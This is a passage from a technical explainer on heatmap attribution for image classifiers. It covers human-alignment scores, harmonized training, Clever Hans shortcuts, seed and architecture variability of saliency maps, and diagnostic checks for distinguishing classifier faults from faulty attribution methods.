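If the part along the sheet has length 3 and the other part length 1, both ratios are 10%. If a network hardly reacts to static, its gradient must therefore point towards other plausible photographs, which makes the gradient look like a picture of something. Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the network still has to tell real photographs apart. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that it therefore keeps its sensitivity along the sheet and loses most of the rest, and their experiments support this.

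Srinivas and colleagues also state a theorem that the best possible classifier has a gradient only on the parts of a picture that carry information about the class. This seems to need a further assumption, because in the earlier heartbeat example the best classifier subtracts the second channel even though that channel has no connection with the label. The theorem would hold if the background were also unrelated to the noise on the object. They also point out that with many varied classes, as in ImageNet, the background often carries information about the class, so a perfect classifier need not ignore it.

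A clear gradient also does not necessarily match people's clicks. Srinivas and colleagues measured clarity by comparing gradients with those of a model that generates images, without involving people. None of the 13 networks trained for robustness in the 2022 comparison had a higher alignment than DenseNet121, which was trained in the ordinary way. The evidence on the other side includes the Wide ResNet-50 at the peak in 2025 and Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which links human-like explanations to 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than their input does.

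### Have the networks changed, or only their gradients?

The decline in alignment might only mean that the gradient is a worse summary of newer networks than of older ones. If newer networks have noisier gradients, the correlation with human maps will fall even if the networks still use the same parts of the picture.

To check this, Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with maps reduced by factors of 4 and 16. Shrinking each side of a map by a factor of 16 averages 256 pixels into one, which cuts independent noise to a sixteenth. A map 224 pixels wide becomes a 14 by 14 grid, as coarse as a Grad-CAM map. The trade-off between accuracy and alignment remained. The 2025 study, which used smoothed gradients, also found the decline, so fine speckle can't be the whole explanation. Neither shrinking the maps nor smoothing the gradients would remove errors that affect entire patches.

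The choice of attribution method is a more serious problem. The Clicktionary study by Linsley and colleagues applied three methods to one network, VGG16. LRP maps had a correlation of 0.33 with the human maps, class activation maps at most 0.10, and sensitivity maps 0.03. The difference between LRP and sensitivity maps, 0.30, is almost three times the gap between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt, which is about 0.11 before division by 0.66. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pictures and human maps, but it suggests that a different method could change the ranking of networks.

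In the appendix of the 2022 paper, Fel and colleagues also computed attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one map, for a vision transformer. Its correlation with human clicks was 0.393. This is slightly above DenseNet121's 38% if they had already divided it by 0.66, and corresponds to an alignment of about 60% if they had not. Both are higher than the 28.7% for the gradient map of the same type of network. Attention rollout isn't necessarily more faithful than the gradient, but a low gradient score doesn't prove that a transformer ignores the parts people click on.

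Tests without heatmaps give better evidence that the networks themselves have changed. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the important area was visible and asked whether each contained an animal. They gave networks the same task and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the picture appeared. BagNet33, which is 63% accurate on ImageNet, resembled people most, and more accurate networks tended to resemble them less. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues reported a similar reversal in how well networks predict the activity of neurons in an area of the monkey brain that processes objects. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and then got worse.

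These measures only partly agree on which networks are human-like. Across the networks in the 2022 study, alignment with people's decisions on the animal task had a correlation of 0.51 with alignment with ClickMe maps, but only 0.21 with alignment with Clicktionary maps, which could be chance. The 2025 paper cites several studies in which networks' decisions, and even their mistakes, came to resemble people's as accuracy rose, so a network's answers can evidently become more human-like even when the evidence it relies on becomes less so.

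Thomas Serre, who leads the Brown group, co-authored both comparisons and the papers on the two games. We would learn more from a replication by other researchers, with other attribution methods, than from another comparison of gradients.

### A poor match can be a correct map

A faithful heatmap of a network that recognises ships partly by the water would get a low alignment score, so the decline, even if real, doesn't show that heatmaps of accurate networks are bad explanations. ClickMe players had also read the object's name before they clicked, so they may have marked the features that would identify it to someone else rather than those they had used themselves.

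Players don't all mark the same things either. When Linsley and colleagues divided Clicktionary pairs by the number of patches they needed, the pairs that needed fewer had sparser maps with stronger peaks. The average human map blends these strategies, so a network that matched the best players exactly would not score 100%.

Fel and colleagues consider two explanations for the decline equally likely. Recent networks may have become better than people at labelling ImageNet, perhaps by using evidence that people overlook, or they may exploit shortcuts that work only because of how ImageNet was put together. A low alignment score would be a concern only in the second case. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, so one would need to test the networks on pictures without the suspected shortcut.

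### Training a network to agree with people

Accuracy and alignment don't have to pull in opposite directions, because a network can learn from human maps directly. Fel and colleagues did this with a training loss they call the neural harmonizer, which is in outline

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i} \Big\lVert \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \Big\rVert_2 \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_k \theta_k^2$$

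Here $g$ is the network's gradient map, $\phi$ the human map, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta_k$ small. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. The comparison of the two maps has three steps:

1. $P_i$ makes a series of smaller and blurrier copies of each map, because clicks are not accurate to the pixel.
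2. $z$ rescales each copy to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only the most important areas count.

Scores of 1, 1, 2 and 8 for four regions become 0, 0, 0 and 1.71, and so do scores of 10, 10, 20 and 80. The network therefore can't reduce the loss just by making its gradient larger or smaller. For photographs without a human map, the loss omits the first term.

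Fel and colleagues trained four networks in this way. The alignment of a vision transformer rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and it also became 4% more accurate. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved in both alignment and accuracy, while EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but only slightly more accurate. Part of the gain in accuracy could come from other parts of the training procedure. Fel and colleagues checked this for VGG16 and ResNet-50, whose accuracy without the harmonizer matched published values, but they don't report such a check for the transformer, which gained most.

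It is less clear whether harmonizing changes the evidence a network uses or only its gradient. The loss acts on the gradient, so the gradient would be expected to look better even if the network still used the same evidence. The transformer's attention rollout hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.393 before harmonizing and 0.38 after. But the harmonized transformer also behaved much more like people on the animal task, for which it had received no human data, and this is hard to explain if only the gradient had changed.

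The earlier ClickMe study by Linsley and colleagues shows more directly that accuracy and alignment can change independently. They compared a plain ResNet-50 with one that had an added attention module, which learns to strengthen some areas of the picture and weaken others. They trained all the networks on about 330,000 photographs, far fewer than ImageNet contains, so accuracy was low. Alignment here is measured on the networks' internal activity, and 100% again means the level of agreement between people.

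| Network | Human data used in training | Accuracy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 36.3% | 44% |
| Plain | ClickMe maps | 38.7% | 31% |
| With attention module | None | 46.1% | 64% |
| With attention module | Boxes around the clicked area | 41.9% | 76% |
| With attention module | ClickMe maps | 50.7% | 89% |

Human maps made the plain network slightly more accurate but less aligned. In the network with the attention module, boxes improved alignment but reduced accuracy, and only the detailed maps improved both. The benefit of human guidance therefore depends on how detailed the guidance is and whether the network's design can use it.

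A network can also become more aligned without seeing any human maps. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a study that Serre co-supervised, kept the design and the data fixed and varied only what the network had to learn. The training goal was a mixture of two tasks:

$$\alpha\, c\, \log p(x) + (1-\alpha)\, \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term rewards the network for giving a high probability to real pictures, as an image generator does. The second rewards it for labelling pictures correctly, and $c$ puts the two terms on a similar scale. Among eleven networks with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, alignment with ClickMe maps was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$. Pure classifiers had diffuse, fragmented maps, and the maps lost focus again when the first term had too much weight.

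This fits the geometric explanation, since training a network to model real pictures should lead it to treat changes along the sheet differently from static. It also shows that the training goal affects alignment independently of design and data, which comparisons between published networks can't establish. But in some cases the cause may be simpler. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wolff and colleagues in which blurring the input of an ordinary classifier reproduced part of the similarity to humans that others had credited to generative models.

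Training on gaze data can also change heatmaps. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on records of where people looked. The network's heatmaps then matched human gaze better than before on every test picture, and better than those of a control network fine-tuned on the same records paired with the wrong pictures. The gains were largest for pictures where different people looked in different places. Those pictures have no single human map to match, so a higher average score is weaker evidence that the heatmaps match any particular person's gaze.

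## Why do equally accurate classifiers give different heatmaps?

Accuracy depends only on how many test pictures a classifier labels correctly, and very different functions can get the same pictures right. Two equally accurate classifiers may therefore rely on different parts of a picture, and if they do, their heatmaps should differ. But heatmaps can also differ for less informative reasons, such as the random starting values used in training.

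### A horse and a copyright tag

The best-known example involves photographs of horses and comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015). The paper compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of everyday objects. One classifier was a deep network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that measures how small patches of a picture differ from a set of typical patches, averages the results over the whole picture and passes them to a linear classifier. Bach and colleagues extended LRP to explain both.

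They measured performance by average precision, which is high if sorting the test pictures by their score for a class puts the pictures of that class at the top. Over all 20 classes, the network was clearly better, at 72.1% against 60.0%. For some classes, though, the two were close:

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network | Fisher vector map marks | Network map marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | A copyright tag in the bottom-left corner | The horse |
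| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | The water below the boat | The boat |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool and grass | The outline of the sheep |

Bach and colleagues tested the tag's influence by removing it from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector map changed completely, while the network's map stayed much the same. The average map over many horse pictures also had high scores in the bottom-left corner, so the first picture was not an exception. The researchers write that the Fisher vector classifier's predictions would get considerably worse without the tag, but they don't give a figure for the change in score, which is needed to show that the classifier itself, and not just its map, depended on the tag.

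The difference may come partly from the training data, not only from the type of classifier. Bach and colleagues trained the Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 photographs, but they fine-tuned the network, which others had already trained, on the 2012 edition of the collection. If tags were rarer on horse pictures in that edition, the network would have been less likely to learn them.

The usual test misses this kind of fault. Suppose, for example, that a test set has 100 pictures of horses and 100 other pictures, and 80 of the horse pictures carry a tag. One classifier recognises 80 of the horses and makes no mistakes on the other pictures. Another labels a picture "horse" whenever it contains a tag.

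| Test pictures | Accuracy of the horse classifier | Accuracy of the tag classifier |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 90% | 90% |
| Tags removed | 90% | 50% |
| Tags moved to 80 of the other pictures | 90% | 10% |

Training and test pictures usually come from one collection split at random, so a tag that predicts the class in the training pictures also predicts it in the test pictures. A larger test set from the same source would only measure the same misleading 90% accuracy more precisely.

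Researchers call such classifiers Clever Hans predictors, as in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

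### The same labels with any gradient

Heatmaps can disagree even when two classifiers give the same label to every possible picture. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for the gradient. The proof starts with any yes-or-no classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous and bounded and has a gradient almost everywhere. It shows that there is a second classifier that always gives the same answer as the first, but whose gradient equals that of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the boundary between yes and no.

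To construct the second classifier, raise $g$ by a constant wherever the answer is yes, until it is positive there, and lower it wherever the answer is no, until it is negative. Adding a constant doesn't change a slope. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, with $x_1$ between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is yes whenever $x_1$ is positive. With $g = x_2$, the construction gives

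$$\hat{h}(x) = \begin{cases} x_2 + 1 & \text{if } x_1 > 0 \\ x_2 - 2 & \text{if } x_1 < 0 \end{cases}$$

This classifier is always right, and its answer depends only on $x_1$. But away from the boundary, its gradient is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the gradient map highlights only $x_2$, the pixel that doesn't affect the answer.

The theorem concerns small changes, and larger changes can reveal what the gradient misses. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the score is 1.5. Changing $x_1$ to −1 lowers the score by 3, while changing $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by only 0.5, so a method that replaces whole pixels would rank the two pixels correctly.

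The theorem also doesn't show that training produces such classifiers. To find out how much gradients vary in practice, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular data sets and 200 on each of two image data sets. The networks differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then repeated this with networks that differed only in which single example was missing from the training data. In this second group, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.3 percentage points, except on German Credit, which has only 800 people, where it was 1.2 points.

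The table shows how similar the gradient maps were between networks with different seeds, measured by rank correlation for tabular data and structural similarity (SSIM) for images. As a baseline, the last column compares maps from the same network for different inputs.

| Data | Same input, different networks | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Income | 0.83 | 0.09 |
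| Epileptic seizures | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Colon tissue | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Accuracy was about 92% on both Fashion-MNIST and colon tissue images. On Fashion-MNIST, one network's maps for two different pictures of clothes were more alike than two networks' maps for the same picture. On colon tissue, the reverse was true by a wide margin. On German Credit, two networks agreed on average on only 1.35 of the five most important features. Maps can therefore be stable or unstable at high accuracy, and you have to train several networks to find out which.

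Black and colleagues propose combining networks by voting and giving no answer when the vote is too close. With ten networks and their significance level of 5%, an answer requires at least nine votes, against one for the runner-up. These ensembles never contradicted one another on the test data, though they gave no answer for about 6% of the Fashion-MNIST pictures. Averaging the gradients of the networks in an ensemble also roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on the main measures.

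### How much of a map is noise from training?

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, examined the same problem with more attribution methods. They trained 30 networks of the ResNet-18 design on ten ImageNet classes, starting from different random weights. Accuracy ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each picture they calculated the mean $\mu$ of the 30 maps and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and compared their overall sizes:

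$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is below 1 if the part that varies between networks is larger than the part they share. It also determines roughly how similar two networks' maps will be. If each map is $\mu$ plus independent noise, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional maps and 0 for unrelated ones, is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

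| Method | SNR | Similarity implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Grad-CAM looks much better than the other methods, but part of its lead may come from the ReLU in its last step. Without negative values, the noise in different maps can't cancel out. Even maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an SNR of 1.73, because every pixel averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Woerl and colleagues also found images for which two networks' Grad-CAM maps differed enough to suggest different interpretations, though they looked for examples with large differences.

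The signal-to-noise ratio of a picture's gradient maps was unrelated to how well the networks predicted its class. A confident, correct prediction is therefore not evidence that another network would produce a similar map.

Differences in starting weights explain only part of the variation between heatmaps. When Woerl and colleagues gave all the networks the same starting weights, the gradient's SNR rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so other random choices, such as the order of the training pictures, must also matter. They also trained small networks of various designs on Fashion-MNIST, 20 of each. Wider layers made the heatmaps more stable and additional layers made them less stable, but adding ReLUs or other nonlinear steps reduced the SNR most. A linear classifier has essentially one best solution, whereas a deep network can have many that are about equally good.

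Averaging the maps of $n$ networks multiplies the SNR by about $\sqrt{n}$, so 30 networks raise it 5.5-fold and 50 raise it sevenfold. For the gradient, the average map has a precise meaning. If an ensemble's score is the average of its networks' scores, then

$$\nabla \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k(x) \right) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f_k(x)$$

and the average gradient map is exactly the gradient map of the ensemble. But it may describe none of the networks in it. Suppose half of them recognise a bird by its beak and half by its tail. The average map marks both, although no network uses both. This suits a researcher who wants to know which parts of a tissue sample predict a disease, which is the use Woerl and colleagues have in mind. Someone who has to explain one particular network's decision needs that network's own map.

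Averaging leaves any bias that the networks share. If all 30 learned the copyright tag, the average map would mark it very clearly.

### Different architectures, different evidence

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared maps across architectures. Their networks predicted people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated pictures were, rather than classes, but the attribution methods work in much the same way. They froze the weights of six pre-trained networks and trained a small additional network on top of each. They repeated the training ten times per architecture, with different random seeds and different divisions of the 1,367 pictures.

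People's authenticity ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with their ratings of picture quality, so a network could predict authenticity ratings by detecting quality. The third column of the table shows how well the predictions matched the authenticity ratings after removing the effect of quality. The last two columns show how well the maps from different seeds agreed.

| Architecture | Correlation with ratings | With quality removed | Agreement between seeds, Grad-CAM | Agreement between seeds, LIME |
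|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

VGG16 performed slightly better than EfficientNetB3 overall but had learned almost nothing about authenticity beyond quality. This comparison doesn't involve heatmaps, so it is good evidence that networks with similar performance really can use different information.

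Heatmaps agreed much less between architectures than between seeds. For Grad-CAM, agreement between architectures was moderate at best, and the two VGG networks produced different maps from the others. For LIME, it was low. A third method masks small squares of the picture and records how the prediction changes. For this method, the correlation was close to zero for every pair of architectures except the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35.

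The LIME result is more convincing than the masking result. LIME gave similar maps for different seeds, so noise in the method can't explain most of the disagreement between architectures. Re Depaolini and Hasson didn't measure agreement between seeds for masking, because masking took hours per picture, and they used only one network per architecture for this comparison. The near-zero correlations for masking could therefore reflect noise in the method as well as real differences. LIME also has a weakness, because its simple models explained only about half of the variation in the networks' predictions.

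The high agreement between seeds is compatible with the results of Woerl and colleagues, because they trained every layer from scratch, while here all ten versions of an architecture shared the same fixed features and could differ only in how they combined them. For the same reason, an engineer who fine-tunes only the top of a pre-trained network will probably get consistent maps, and could easily conclude by mistake that they show the only evidence a classifier could use.

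### The effect of the training loss

Two networks can have the same architecture and data but still learn different functions because they had different training goals. The usual goal is to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. *Supervised contrastive learning* instead trains the network to describe each picture by a list of numbers $z$, so that pictures of the same class have similar lists and pictures of different classes have dissimilar ones. For picture $i$, the loss is

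$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of other pictures with the same label and $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar pictures count. After this training, a linear classifier fitted to the network's features supplies the class scores.

In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) compared the Grad-CAM maps of networks trained with the two losses. They deleted pixels in the order the heatmap ranked them and measured the area under the curve of the remaining score, so a lower value should mean a more faithful map. They also measured how similar a map stayed when they added slight noise to the picture, and how similar the maps for two different classes were.

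| Data and loss | Accuracy | Area under the score curve | Similarity after noise | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.3% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 94.8% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet-S50, cross-entropy | 89.2% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-S50, contrastive | 85.9% | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The contrastive networks were less accurate but had better areas and more stable maps. However, the area depends on confidence, just as AOPC does, and Arrighi and colleagues don't report correcting for it. They suggest that contrastive networks may handle damaged pictures better, which would make the test more reliable without making the maps more faithful. The contrastive networks were also trained on more heavily altered pictures, for example with random colour changes, so the loss was not the only difference.

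One result on ImageNet-S50 was unfavorable to the contrastive networks. Their maps changed less from one class to another, which is a weakness in maps meant to explain why a network chose a particular class.

Arrighi and colleagues also tested triplet loss, which compares each picture with one from the same class and one from a different class. On ImageNet-S50 these networks were only 82.6% accurate, and the highest point of the map fell on the object in 67% of pictures, compared with 84% for cross-entropy and 85% for the contrastive loss. They consider these figures too noisy to interpret because the standard deviations are as large as 0.37. But a yes-or-no result that averages 0.84 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16} \approx 0.37$ however many pictures there are, so this spread between pictures is a poor measure of the uncertainty of the average. The lower figure for triplet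 loss is therefore probably real, whereas the difference between 84% and 85% is too small to matter.

In a smaller study, the most accurate networks did not have the best maps. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small "student" networks to imitate the class probabilities of a larger "teacher", to give the correct labels, or to do a mixture of both. Among the students, those that only imitated the teacher were the most accurate, at 84.4%, but those trained only on the correct labels had the best maps on measures of faithfulness and of overlap with the object. The teacher was only 81.5% accurate, but its maps scored better than the students' on three of the four measures. The teacher and students had different architectures, so only the comparison among students isolates the effect of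 the training goal.

The loss can affect the maps even if it changes only the last layer. *How to Probe* (2025) compared cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy for training a last layer on top of pre-trained vision transformers. It measured localisation on grids of pictures from different classes, where the map for a class should mark the picture of that class. The table gives the change in localisation score, in percentage points, when binary cross-entropy replaced cross-entropy, as a range across three attribution methods.

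| Pre-training | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, binary cross-entropy | Change in localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 73.2% | 72.8% | +0.4 to +15.7 |
| DINO (without labels) | 77.2% | 77.6% | +4.8 to +11.7 |
| MoCo v3 (without labels) | 76.3% | 75.1% | +3.3 to +4.4 |

Localisation improved in all nine cases, while accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points and rose in one case. The results for ResNet-50 went in the same direction.

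The formulas for the two losses suggest a reason. If $s_c$ is the score for class $c$, cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy turn it into a probability in different ways:

$$\text{cross-entropy: } p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} \qquad\qquad \text{binary: } p_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_c}}$$

In the first formula, adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the picture. For example, adding five times the brightness of a corner pixel to every score would make that pixel prominent in every gradient map without changing any prediction. Cross-entropy does not prevent this, but binary cross-entropy does, because any change to a score changes its probability. With plain gradient descent, cross-entropy's updates to the last layer also add up to zero over the classes. The part of the weights that all classes share therefore keeps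 its random starting value, as did the weight for the upper-left stroke in the classifier trained only on 8s and 9s.

Explaining the difference between two scores instead of a single score avoids the problem, because anything added to both scores cancels. The map then explains something more specific, such as why the network predicted "horse" rather than "cow".

### Is the classifier at fault, or the method?

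If a heatmap for "horse" marks the corner of a photograph, the classifier may rely on something there, or the attribution method may have marked it by mistake. Four checks help distinguish these cases, and the first two take little work because they use the network you already have.

| Check | Suggests a faulty classifier | Suggests a faulty method |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the marked region | The score changes much more than for other regions of the same size | The score hardly changes |
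| Randomise the weights | The mark disappears | The mark remains |
| Retrain with other seeds | The mark returns, and altering the region matters each time | The marks move, but the effect of altering each region stays the same |
| Plant a known cue | The method finds the cue | The method misses the cue |

Altering the region is the most direct check, but it can mislead whether or not the score changes. If the picture contains two tags, removing one may have no effect because the other is enough. Pasting the tag into a picture of a car is therefore a useful second test. If the score for "horse" rises, the classifier is responding to the tag. Filling the area with nearby background is safer than covering it with a black rectangle, which is unlike the images the network was trained on. Altering other regions in the same way provides a baseline. Even a real effect doesn't prove that the region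 is a shortcut, because the classifier may be using it as a suppressor to cancel noise elsewhere.

The randomisation test can expose a method that mainly reproduces the input image, including the tag. If the tag disappears from the heatmap after randomisation, that is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because a method that produced pure noise would also pass.

Retraining also helps locate the cause of a fault. If five new networks all respond to the tag, the cause is probably in the training data, and choosing another seed won't help. Bach and colleagues recommend adding pictures so that the tag no longer predicts the class, or choosing a different model. If only one network responds to the tag, that network learned an unusual solution, and replacing it may be enough. Telling these cases apart requires altering the region and testing every network, not just comparing the maps, because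 maps can vary from seed to seed even when the networks respond to the same things.

Planting a cue takes the most work, because it requires a new set of training pictures in which only the cue predicts the label, as in the bird experiment by Zhou, Booth and colleagues. A method that fails to mark the cue in an accurate network of the same architecture is unsuitable for finding such faults. A method that succeeds may still miss the real cue if that cue is harder to mark. For example, it may find a small tag in a corner but miss a cue spread over the whole picture, such as a slight change of colour, so you would need to plant that kind of cue as well.
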